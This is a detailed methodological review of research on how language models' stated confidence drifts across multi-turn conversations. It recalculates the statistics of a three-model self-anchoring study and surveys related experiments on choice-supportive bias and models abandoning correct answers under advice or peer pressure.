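Under elaboration, ECE varied significantly across turns in Claude (*p* < .001) and GPT-5.2 (*p* = .023), but not in Gemini (*p* = .110). Harshavardhan counts the hypothesis as supported in the first two models. However, the hypothesis was that ECE would rise, and the test only shows whether it differed between turns. Claude's ECE fluctuated and ended slightly below where it started. Only GPT-5.2 ended with a clearly higher ECE, at 0.629, and its lowest value came one turn earlier.

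Most of the error came from the open-ended questions, on which Claude stated between 75% and 95% confidence while the study scored almost none of its answers as correct. On technical questions, Claude was about 95% confident and 80% accurate by the fifth turn, and on factual questions its confidence and accuracy nearly matched. Claude's drop in confidence therefore brought its confidence slightly closer to its accuracy, at least by the study's scoring.

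### One effect in three forms?

Harshavardhan concludes that self-anchoring occurs in all three models but takes a different form in each. Claude's confidence falls, while GPT-5.2's rises on open-ended questions. Gemini's confidence doesn't change, but its calibration error stays at about 0.33, whereas across fresh repeats the error drops to almost zero. On this reading, Gemini's calibration would naturally improve with repeated exposure to a question, but seeing its own answers prevents this.

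The paper links these differences to training. Claude's training may have taught it to hedge when users keep asking for more, and GPT-5.2's may have strengthened its tendency to trust a repeated claim. These are guesses, since the study compared finished models and did not vary their training.

The evidence for the three forms is uneven. Claude's fall is statistically significant and larger than the change across fresh repeats. GPT-5.2's rise of 2.6 points comes from five questions, and the paper reports no separate test of it. Gemini's form is the hardest to accept. The study defines self-anchoring as a nonzero CDS, and Gemini's CDS was practically zero, so Gemini showed no self-anchoring by that definition. None of the five hypotheses was about a failure to improve. A model also can't learn from earlier fresh conversations, so the sudden drop in Gemini's error between the first and second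 must have some other cause.

If each model can show self-anchoring in its own way, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against it. A rise, a fall and no change in confidence have all been treated as evidence for the effect. If the test is whether confidence changes significantly, one of the three families showed the effect. That is weak support for a general bias, but it doesn't show that Gemini and GPT-5.2 are free of it, because 15 questions could easily miss a modest shift.

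Harshavardhan acknowledges several of the limits. The sample was too small to analyse the domains separately, and Harshavardhan strongly recommends repeating the study with all 150 questions. A model's reported probability may not reflect its internal confidence. Scoring open-ended answers as right or wrong is crude and may have added noise to the ECE. Harshavardhan also wants experiments that vary how much of the model's earlier text remains in view, to help separate the effect of the answer from that of the longer conversation.

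The paper recommends that developers monitor confidence throughout a conversation and periodically reset the context. Resetting is questionable advice for Claude, because a fresh conversation would bring back its higher confidence on open-ended questions, where the study found it was already far too confident.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No direct replication appears to have been published by December 2026, on the same models or their successors. The closest check on newer models is a control in *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, September 2026), which tested how easily ten models give up right answers to questions about computer-generated images, such as whether a stack of blocks would tip over. Each model gave an answer, a short justification and a confidence figure. For the control, the experimenters then showed the model some of these replies again and asked only for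 a final answer in the same format.

This control is close to a two-turn version of the elaboration condition. The user adds no information and expresses no opinion, and the model sees its own answer. The results for the Claude, GPT and Gemini models follow, with changes calculated before rounding.

| Model | First stated confidence | Second stated confidence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
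| Claude Opus 5 | 75.0% | 74.1% | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67.7% | 67.7% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 95.5% | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8% | 92.0% | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.0% | 98.3% | +0.3 |

The other five models changed by between zero and 1.2 points. Each average covers several hundred questions, though only 361 of Gemini's 641 replies had a usable confidence figure both times. The changes are tiny, and Jawaid and colleagues give no margins of error for them, so they are weak evidence for Harshavardhan's pattern, even though Opus 5 fell and the GPT and Gemini models rose. Claude Sonnet 5, the closest relative of the Claude model that Harshavardhan tested, didn't fall.

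Factual questions produced no drift. Both Claude models began at 75% or below, so their confidence had room to move in either direction, but it barely changed. This fits the idea that confidence is stable when a question has a definite answer. A single request for a final answer may also be too weak to cause drift that builds up over four rounds of elaboration, and the study did not include questions of interpretation, where Harshavardhan found the largest changes.

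Models sometimes changed their answers even when their confidence held steady. When asked for a final answer, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 12.8% of its correct answers, while Claude Opus 5 abandoned none.

In older open models, the wording of a follow-up can matter a lot. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, then asked it to answer each one again, adding "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." The model's stated confidence fell by 10 points on average, but by only 1 point when the follow-up was "Again, briefly". Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from the longer wording, which hints that the answer might be wrong, rather than from the model seeing its earlier answer.

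In Qwen2.5-7B, confidence fell on average after every type of follow-up Tran used, across six sets of questions. No other family showed this consistent drop, and in Microsoft's Phi-4 confidence rose after all four main types. The result also depended on how confidence was measured. After the longer request to answer again, the average probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the words of its answer rose by 14 points, while its stated confidence fell. Tran labels this part of the work exploratory, and it covers no commercial models.

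Confidence does climb in some long exchanges. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated one another and estimated their chance of winning during the debate. Their average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although two opponents can't both become more likely to win. Even when the experimenters told models that their chance was 50%, the estimate rose to 57.1%. Harshavardhan predicted such a rise, but a debater is assigned a side and has to answer an opponent, so its own earlier speeches may not be the cause.

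Pressure from the user can also damage calibration in several model families. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B three sets of questions, then tried to talk the models out of their answers. The expected calibration error of stated confidence rose at the second turn in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. For Llama on trivia questions, it rose from 0.22 to 0.42. Because the user was arguing with the model, this is evidence about persuasion. Neutral follow-ups have not yet produced such a consistent result across families.

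If the effects are as large as Harshavardhan estimates, a proper replication would need only about 20 questions to detect Claude's fall reliably and about 60 to detect GPT-5.2's rise. The 150 questions already written would be enough for both, and the same test could include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

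## What the figures of the three-model test can bear

Harshavardhan's published tables are detailed enough for readers to check by hand much of the case for three forms of self-anchoring. Claude's fall in confidence holds up fairly well, at least as a description of the few questions it came from. The form attributed to Gemini, a calibration error that fails to improve, almost certainly comes from the way the study scored answers. The recalculations that follow are not in the paper and use only its published figures, so rounding can affect the last digit.

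### Fresh conversations can't improve

The supposed natural improvement in Gemini's calibration comes from the fresh-repeats condition, where the model's expected calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.327 in the first conversation to 0.005 in the second. Nothing carries over between fresh conversations, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes one repeat from another, so the expected ECE is the same in all of them. Yet ECE also dropped after the first repeat in the other two models, from 0.292 to 0.055 in Claude and from 0.354 to 0.123 in GPT-5.2. Confidence changed by less than one percentage point on average between the first repeat and the fifth, which is too little to explain these drops, so the number of answers marked correct must have changed.

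It is possible to work out how many of Gemini's answers the scorer marked wrong. The effect sizes of the paper's rank tests are consistent only with 15 questions per model in the fresh-repeats condition, the same number as in the elaboration condition. If Gemini was almost 100% confident every time and the scorer marked ten answers right and five wrong, the ECE would be about |10/15 − 1|, or 0.333. Gemini's other ECE values also correspond to whole numbers of wrong answers.

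| Turn or repeat | ECE, elaboration | Wrong answers that fit | ECE, fresh repeats | Wrong answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 5 | 0.327 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 3 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.332 | 5 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.066 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 5 | 0.005 | 0 |

There are also five open-ended questions, and Harshavardhan places the drop mainly in that domain. The scorer most likely marked all five answers wrong in the first conversation and then either marked them all right or left them out. Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If each question had a fixed probability of being marked right, the probability of all five being wrong in the first conversation and right in the next four would be at most about 4 in a million.

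The other half of the contrast is also wrong. The paper describes Gemini's ECE under elaboration as flat at about 0.333 across all turns, but its own table gives 0.199 at the second turn and 0.066 at the fourth. So the figures show neither the natural improvement that self-anchoring is supposed to have suppressed nor the flat ECE that is supposed to have resulted.

GPT-5.2's final ECE of 0.629 looks doubtful for a similar reason. With 15 questions and high confidence, an error that large requires about nine wrong answers, and only five of the questions were open-ended. The model would have had to fail several factual or technical questions it had first answered with near certainty. It may have done so, or the scorer may have marked replies wrong because they didn't restate the original answer, which the prompt "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" doesn't require. Harshavardhan says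 that all the code and data are in a public repository, so reading the replies and their scores could settle the matter.

Small samples are a separate problem because they inflate the ECE. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that the usual binned ECE was well above zero even with 200 examples. With only 15 answers, all at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of 0.064. Claude's rise from 0.055 to 0.112 over the later fresh repeats could therefore be due to chance. But chance inflates the ECE of every repeat equally, so the sudden drop after the first repeat still needs an explanation.

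### What the tests of calibration error compared

The third hypothesis was that ECE would grow over the turns. Harshavardhan tested it with an analysis of variance, which produces the statistic *F* by comparing the variation between groups with the variation inside them. Interpreting *F* requires its two degrees of freedom, which reflect how many groups and values went into the test. Harshavardhan reports 4 and 56, which are the correct values for following 15 questions over five turns.

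The printed *p*-values don't match them. Nor do the effect sizes. The paper gives eta squared (η²), the share of the variation that the groups account for, and *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a statistical primer, shows how to recover it in its partial form from *F* and the degrees of freedom:

$$\eta_p^2=\frac{F\times df_1}{F\times df_1+df_2}$$

In a simple comparison of groups, the partial and ordinary forms are the same. The next table compares the printed results with recalculated ones, first using 4 and 56 degrees of freedom and then 2 and 12.

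| Model | *F* | *p*, printed | *p*, (4, 56) | *p*, (2, 12) | η², printed | η², (4, 56) | η², (2, 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.77 | < .001 | < .001 | < .001 | .791 | .619 | .791 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.24 | .023 | .001 | .023 | .466 | .272 | .466 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.67 | .110 | .041 | .110 | .308 | .160 | .308 |

The figures all agree to the third decimal if the degrees of freedom are 2 and 12, which fit three groups of five values. The study had three domains, five questions in each domain and five turns, so the five values could be either questions or turns. In both cases, the tests most likely compared factual, technical and open-ended questions, not earlier and later turns. Seven questions followed over three turns would give the same degrees of freedom, but no part of the study was designed that way. The scorer marked most open-ended answers wrong, so a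 large difference between domains is expected and is not evidence that calibration drifts.

Mismatches like this are common. *statcheck* (Nuijten and Polanin, 2020) describes a program that recalculates *p*-values from the other printed figures, and cites a survey in which about one psychology paper in eight had an error that could change whether a result was significant. The Gemini test has an error of that kind, since *p* would be .041 if the printed degrees of freedom were right. *statcheck* also points out an innocent cause, which is that researchers sometimes correct only part of a result for unequal variation across repeated measurements, for instance by printing corrected degrees of freedom beside an uncorrected *p*-value. A partial correction can't fully explain the mismatch here, whichever part was corrected, because this kind of correction shrinks both degrees of freedom in proportion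 and so leaves η² unchanged.

A smaller slip concerns Gemini's drift. The abstract gives *t* = 0.38 and *p* = .710, while the results table gives *t* = 1.47 and *p* = .164. The table also gives an effect size *d* of 0.379, so the abstract's *t* seems to be *d* reported by mistake, with a *p*-value calculated from it. Neither version is significant. A program like statcheck would pass both, since each *p*-value matches its *t*.

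### Claude's fall, question by question

The drift figures are much more consistent with one another. For Claude, a *t* of −2.43 with 14 degrees of freedom does give *p* = .029, and dividing *t* by the square root of 15 gives the published *d* of −0.627.

The figures also imply that Claude lost confidence on all five open-ended questions, which the paper doesn't mention. Claude's average drift of −3.2 points and its *t* together imply a standard deviation of about 5.1 points across the 15 questions. Confidence did not move on the factual questions and hardly moved on the technical ones, so nearly all of that spread must come from the open-ended questions, where the average fall was 9.4 points. Even with the most generous rounding, the standard deviation among those five can't exceed 4.7 points. It would have been at least 5.2 if confidence had held steady or risen on even one of them.

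Five questions are a small sample. If rises and falls were equally likely, all five would go the same way about once in 16 tries. The comparison with fresh repeats is no more broadly based. Its *p* of .036 can be reproduced exactly by assuming that 23 of the 30 drift scores in the two conditions were tied, presumably at zero. The result would then depend on the other seven scores.

The measured fall is probably an overestimate. With so few questions and so much spread, the average fall had to reach 2.8 points to count as significant, so a true fall of one or two points would have been detected only if it had been measured as larger than it was. A repeat designed to detect a fall of 3.2 points might well be too small.

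Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn about the opposite mistake, too much certainty. In their simulations of right-or-wrong scores, standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and did worse with fewer. If a model gets every question right, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The zero drift on factual questions could be misread in the same way, because five unchanged scores have no spread but don't prove that a sixth would be unchanged.

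The paper's results table overstates how well the fall supports the theory. It lists the fall as partial support for the first hypothesis, while noting that the hypothesis predicted a rise. A one-sided test of that prediction would give Claude a *p* of about .99. The paper doesn't link to the registration, so readers can't tell whether the prediction of a rise came before or after the definition of self-anchoring that allows either direction.

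The paper also doesn't explain when the confidence figures were collected. If they came from the prompt that appeared once per question at a random point, Claude's fall in confidence might partly reflect when that prompt appeared.

### What is left after correction

The paper says it corrects for multiple testing within each model using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. GPT-5.2's three *p*-values are .023, .181 and .230. For any of them to pass, the smallest would have to be at most .0167, the second at most .033, or the third at most .05. None meets its threshold, yet the paper marks the .023 as significant. Claude's three results do pass.

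Correcting within each model makes sense for someone interested in only one of them. The study's main claim is about which models show the effect, so the correction should cover all nine tests. Only Claude's test of calibration error, which probably compared domains, then stays significant under either Holm's procedure or Benjamini–Hochberg. Claude's drift would not be significant even after correcting for just the three drift tests, since its p-value of .029 is above the threshold of .0167.

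These results don't show that GPT-5.2 and Gemini lack the effect. With 15 questions, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if *d* is close to 0.8. If GPT-5.2's observed *d* of 0.36 is the true size, the study had about a 25% chance of detecting it.

The study is more informative in percentage points than those odds suggest. The 90% interval for GPT-5.2's average drift runs from −0.2 to +1.6 points, and Gemini's runs from about zero to +0.2. Both are well within 5 points of zero, so a large average shift in either model is unlikely on this mix of questions. But the mix matters, because the models had almost no room to become more confident on two-thirds of the questions.

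### Claude against GPT-5.2

The best evidence in the study is a comparison that Harshavardhan didn't run, a direct test of the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2. The published figures are enough for it. Dividing each average by its *t* gives a standard error of 0.0132 for Claude and 0.0050 for GPT-5.2. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

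$$\Delta=-0.032-0.007=-0.039,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{0.0132^2+0.0050^2}\approx 0.014$$

The difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero, with a *p* of about .013, and would remain significant after a Holm correction for comparing all three pairs of models. This suggests that confidence changes differently in the two models, and the average changes lie on opposite sides of zero. The difference is weaker evidence that GPT-5.2's confidence rises, because GPT-5.2's own interval includes zero and a fall in Claude's confidence alone could produce the same difference.

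If both models answered the same 15 questions, it would be better to compare them question by question, which the raw data would allow. Either way, almost all of the gap comes from the open-ended questions. The models differ by 12 points on these, which adds 4 points to the gap between their overall averages, and the technical questions reduce that gap by a fraction of a point. A few different open-ended questions could have changed the result.

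### A repeat that would settle it

The easiest useful step is to rescore the existing replies without knowing which turn or condition they came from. That would show whether any of the calibration results remain. Rescoring won't fix the shortage of questions, so someone would have to run the experiment again with more.

A new study should separate the type of question from the room confidence has to move. In the original study, the factual questions started near 100% confidence and the open-ended ones lower, so either difference could explain why confidence drifted only on the open-ended questions. The new study should use hard factual questions on which all the models start between about 50% and 90%. The researcher should find these in a pilot and then measure starting confidence again, because questions chosen for low confidence in one run tend to score closer to the average in the next.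 The study should also include open-ended questions, but only to measure changes in confidence, because calibration error can't be calculated without right answers.

At every turn, the model should give its current answer and a confidence figure, and the researcher should check the answer against the same fixed key. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) uses this procedure, but its conversations reveal new information at each turn, so confidence ought to rise. In the three-model test, the follow-ups must add no information, and the researcher must drop the prompt about what the model is least confident about. Recording the answer matters because it can change while confidence rises. When Zhang and colleagues tried to talk Llama 3.1 8B out of its answers, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence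 rose.

Asking the model for its confidence at each turn could itself cause drift. The researcher can avoid this by asking in a copy of the transcript and continuing the original without the question, because the model receives the whole conversation as text each time.

Four conditions would isolate the model's own answer as the cause:

- fresh conversations
- elaboration with the answer in view
- the same conversation with the answer blanked out
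- the same conversation with the answer attributed to the user, the comparison behind the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported

Drift would be self-anchoring if it disappeared when the model's earlier answer was blanked out, while any drift that remained would have to come from the follow-ups or the length of the conversation.

Suppose that drift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, about twice Claude's figure, because confidence would have more room to move. The study would then need about 230 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power, with the 5% significance level divided among the three pairs of models. Asking three models 250 factual questions three times each in all four conditions would take 9,000 conversations, and a matching open-ended set would double that. The study would also need a second model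 from each developer to support any conclusion about families.

To measure calibration, Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of answers rather than equal width, and a version of ECE that subtracts the estimated inflation. Zhang and colleagues report ECE separately for each turn. They also report the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and needs no bins.

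The registration has to specify the scoring as strictly as the hypotheses. If a language model does the scoring, researchers using Vaccaro's template commit beforehand to the model's version and exact prompt, and state how they will handle refusals and disagreements between scorers. Vaccaro also encourages them to archive every input and output. The scorer should receive the answers in shuffled order, with no sign of which turn or condition each came from.

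The plan should then state what each result would mean. A fall in Claude and a rise in GPT, each significant after correction, would establish that the two models move in opposite directions. If every model's 90% interval fell within 3 points of zero, self-anchoring would be too small to matter on these questions. The fresh repeats check the whole apparatus, because their calibration error should differ only by chance from the first to the fifth. If it again drops after the first, the fault is in the scoring, and the researcher should fix that before looking at any other result.

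## Showing or hiding a model's first answer

Harshavardhan's test could not separate the effect of a model's earlier answer from the effects of the follow-up questions and the longer conversation. An older experiment isolates the effect of the earlier answer by showing it to the model in some trials and hiding it in others. Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, released the study as a preprint in July 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026. The figures below are from the preprint. Gemma 3 12B became about 21 percentage points more confident when it could see its own answer, whereas Claude's confidence fell when Harshavardhan asked it to elaborate.

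### Two turns and a fictitious adviser

In the first turn, the model answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The wrong option is 50% above or below the right one, and at that distance Gemma 3 12B gets about three-quarters of the questions right. The experimenters record the model's answer and token confidence.

In the second prompt, the experimenters tell the model that another language model, trained on the same dataset, has also answered. They invented this adviser, so they can choose its answer and stated accuracy. The adviser agrees with the model, disagrees, or gives neutral advice, in which "xx" replaces its answer. Its stated accuracy ranges from 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 100%. The experimenters either leave the model's first answer visible in the transcript or replace it with "xx" too. The model then gives a final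 answer. Two ways of displaying the first answer, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels make 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each.

When a model's first answer is hidden, its input shows only that it gave one. Researchers can't do the same with people, who remember their first answer and how sure they were of it, so human studies only have the visible condition. In one study that Kumaran and colleagues cite, people first judged which way a field of dots was moving, and their later estimates of the exact direction were heavily biased towards that judgment.

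Throughout, the study tracks the model's confidence in its first choice, even when the model switches to the other option. In the baseline condition, the model receives neutral advice and its first answer is hidden. It has no new information, so any change of answer comes from randomness in how models pick tokens or from small differences in the prompt.

### More confidence without more evidence

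Across all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible, the model changed it only after opposing advice, in 39.2% of those trials. When it was hidden, the model changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with opposing advice and almost never with supporting advice. The averages therefore imply that, with its first answer hidden, the model also changed its answer in about 12% of baseline trials, where no advice opposed it.

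A consistent reasoner who learns nothing new should keep the same answer. The model was therefore right never to change its answer when it could see it, and the 12% rate of changed answers is the error. The bias appears in the model's confidence. With neutral advice in both cases, average confidence rose by 0.001 between the two turns at baseline and by 0.210 when the model could see its answer. Its accuracy could not have risen in the second case, since it kept every answer.

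Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to be surer of an option, or to think better of it, because one has chosen it. The 0.210 is Kumaran and colleagues' over/underconfidence score, which is the model's average final confidence minus an ideal reasoner's confidence. Neutral advice doesn't change an ideal reasoner's confidence, so in that condition the score is the change in the model's confidence from the first turn to the last. Harshavardhan's Confidence Drift Score is similar, but it uses stated confidence instead of token confidence.

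### How far advice should move a model

When there is real advice, the ideal comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident in option B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy says A. If B is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If A is right, the adviser is correct, which happens 70% of the time. The model's confidence in B should therefore be

$$P(B\mid \text{adviser says }A)=\frac{0.30\times 0.80}{0.30\times 0.80+0.70\times 0.20}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx 0.63$$

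That is a fall of 17 points, and the model should still answer B. If the adviser had said B, confidence should have risen to 0.90.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B overreacted to opposing advice, which moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. Supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far as it should have. In the example, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would take the model's confidence from 0.80 to 0.37, and it would switch to A.

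The 2.58 figure is easily distorted because Kumaran and colleagues compute the ratio separately for each trial. If a model is 99% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall by half a point under Bayes' rule, so a fall of five points counts as a tenfold overreaction. When the adviser is no better than a coin toss, confidence shouldn't change at all, and the ratio is undefined. The preprint doesn't explain how those trials were handled. The over/underconfidence score is safer, and it also shows a large overreaction. After opposing advice, the model's confidence averaged 30 points below the ideal.

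The confidence levels at which the model switched are easier to interpret because, with two options, opposing advice should reverse a choice only if the model's confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. In a larger run with 10,000 questions per condition, Kumaran and colleagues estimated the confidence at which Gemma 3 12B switched half the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence at which Gemma 3 12B switched half the time |
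|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with no information could usually persuade the model to change an answer it held with 70% confidence. The model nearly always changed its answer below the threshold, but mostly kept it only a little above it.

The comparison assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently, although according to the prompt they were trained on the same dataset. If they tended to make the same mistakes, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the Bayes' rule calculation assumes here. The modest figure of 1.1 for supporting advice could then understate how much the model overreacts to that advice.

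Choice-supportive bias raises the model's confidence in its first answer, while excessive weight on opposition lowers it. When the adviser disagreed, the model's final confidence was 9 points above the ideal if it could see its first answer and 30 points below if the answer was hidden. A programmer who hides a model's earlier answers to curb its overconfidence may therefore make it much easier to talk out of right ones.

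Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone can't explain these results, because a sycophantic model should give too much weight to supporting advice as well as opposing advice. They also found no confirmation bias, which is giving extra weight to evidence for what one already believes, but this finding covers only the condition in which the model's first answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, confidence after supporting advice was mostly above 90%, which left little room to detect extra weight. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. The models it tested had to revise conclusions over several turns, which is a very different task from weighing one piece of advice about a city.

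### Copying, context or ownership

Three further experiments examined why a visible answer has this effect. The first tested whether the model merely copies the visible letter without reading the question again. The task was to pick the even number from two two-digit numbers, which the model always gets right. When the experimenters planted the wrong answer in its first turn, the model changed it in 74.5% of trials, but it changed its own, correct answer in only 8.8%, so it does read the question again. This is weaker evidence about hard questions, because a model can easily identify 47 as odd but may have little basis for rejecting a doubtful latitude.

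The second possibility is that text in the conversation outweighs knowledge the model acquired in training. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model could see the facts as well as any earlier answer it was shown. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of trials with the earlier answer hidden and 17.2% with it visible. The gap was 16 points, compared with 19 in the main experiment, so most of the effect clearly remained. The preprint's main text reports no significant difference between the two experiments, but a figure caption describes the effect as significantly lower in this one.

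In the third experiment, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive to be consistent with one's own choices, and that a model doesn't anchor on just any earlier answer.

However, besides changing the name, their prompt added a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer. A reader would discount an answer with that warning no matter who had written it.

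*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) found a different result with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. The study used four-option questions that the model got right only some of the time. A one-line note in favour of a wrong option led it to abandon 27.6% of its right answers. First showing the model its earlier reasoning and answer weakened the note's effect by 22.3 points when the text was presented as its own, and by 22.2 points when it was presented as another participant's.

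The two findings may be compatible, because Gemma was shown only an answer letter, while Qwen was shown a worked solution, which can be convincing regardless of who wrote it. Ni also tested a bare answer credited to someone else, the closest match to the Gemma experiment, but too many replies exceeded the length limit to support a conclusion.

Showing Qwen its earlier reasoning also made its mistakes harder to correct. A note naming the right option corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers when nothing came before the note, but only 23.3% when its own reasoning was visible.

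### The same test in other models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiment with four other models. The next table shows the three that followed advice, with Gemma 3 12B for comparison. The middle columns show how often each model changed its answer after opposing advice. The last column shows the gap between hidden and visible answers across all three kinds of advice.

| Model | Questions per condition | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer visible | Gap over all advice |
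|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,000 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 500 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 points |
| o1-preview | 150 | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 points |

The four models look alike in the last column, but GPT-4o behaved differently from the rest. When the advice was neutral, showing GPT-4o its first answer cut its changes of mind from 35.2% to 0.7%, but when the advice opposed that answer, showing it made almost no difference. The preprint's explanation is a ceiling effect, since GPT-4o was so sensitive to opposing advice that it changed its answer nearly every time. OpenAI's other model, o1-preview, behaved much more like Google's Gemma models than like GPT-4o.

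The OpenAI and Gemma models didn't answer the same questions. GPT-4o got 93% of the original questions right, so for the OpenAI models the experimenters moved the wrong option to within 6.25% of the right one. That lowered their accuracy to about 78%, compared with about 75% for the smaller Gemma and 82% for the larger. Matching accuracy was sensible, but the different questions could account for some of the difference between the developers' models.

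Confidence scores exist for three of the models. A positive score means the model was more confident than an ideal reasoner would be, and a negative score means it was less confident.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Neutral | Visible | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Supporting | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
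| Supporting | Visible | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposing | Visible | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

Showing the first answer raised confidence in all three models whatever the advice, so the effect has the same direction in both families. The families differed in which kind of advice produced the largest increase. In the Gemma models, confidence rose most when the adviser disagreed, by 35 to 39 points. In GPT-4o, it rose most with neutral advice, by 29 points, and by only 6 points when the adviser disagreed. Just replacing GPT-4o's answer with "xx" also lowered its confidence by 15 points, so the hidden condition is not a neutral baseline for that model.

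Gemma 3 27B's score of 0.007 is close to what perfect reasoning would produce only because two large errors cancel out. A test that always kept the model's answer visible and always opposed that answer would have found no bias.

When the model's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence 3.40 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, and GPT-4o's 2.44 times as much. For supporting advice, the ratios were 1.26 and 1.08. OpenAI doesn't release o1-preview's logits, so the study could test whether that model sticks to its answers but not whether it becomes overconfident or overreacts by the Bayesian standard.

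The preprint lists the fifth model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as DeepSeek R1, but the identifier beside that name belongs to an older 7B chat model. It did little better than chance on latitudes, so the experimenters instead asked it which of two five-digit numbers was divisible by 8, and it was right 74.2% of the time. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), and the adviser's stated accuracy made no difference. Because the model evidently couldn't use the advice, Kumaran and colleagues did not analyse it further. They plot how often it changed its answer with the first answer visible and hidden, but give no statistical test of the difference, so the study doesn't establish whether this model has the bias.

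The preprint reports the three experiments on causes only for Gemma 3 12B, so it does not show whether GPT-4o or o1-preview would hold on to an answer credited to another model. Of the models that followed advice, only Gemma 3 12B has reported results on questions about anything other than latitude. It showed the same bias on four-option factual questions, where it was right 40.5% of the time. A regression fitted to those answers, using its confidence in its first answer, the advice and whether the first answer was visible, also predicted its behaviour on school mathematics problems well. None of the five models is current in December 2026 or is a Claude model.

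### Newer models under opposition

Most newer models still change many correct answers when given a contrary one. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a line attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4, the line overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers than before, although Google makes both Gemini and Gemma. The prompt didn't state how accurate the source was, so these figures can't be compared with a Bayesian benchmark. Some trust in a verified source is reasonable, and the figures show only that models often followed the source on questions they could answer correctly unaided.

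The protection a visible answer gives is much less uniform. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four open models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands?" They kept the questions each model got right, then had three scripted peers insist on the same wrong answer. They either left the model's own answer visible or replaced it with "(answer submitted)".

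| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | +81 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | +34 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | +11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | −19 points |

Llama gave in to the peers more often when its correct first answer was visible. The gap of 19 points, over 542 questions, is unlikely to be chance. But it may be due more to the prompt format than to Llama, because only Llama received the exchange as a chat, with the peers' messages in the user's turn. The other three models continued a plain transcript. Ni and Zou registered the hidden condition in advance, but their comparison of hidden with visible answers was exploratory.

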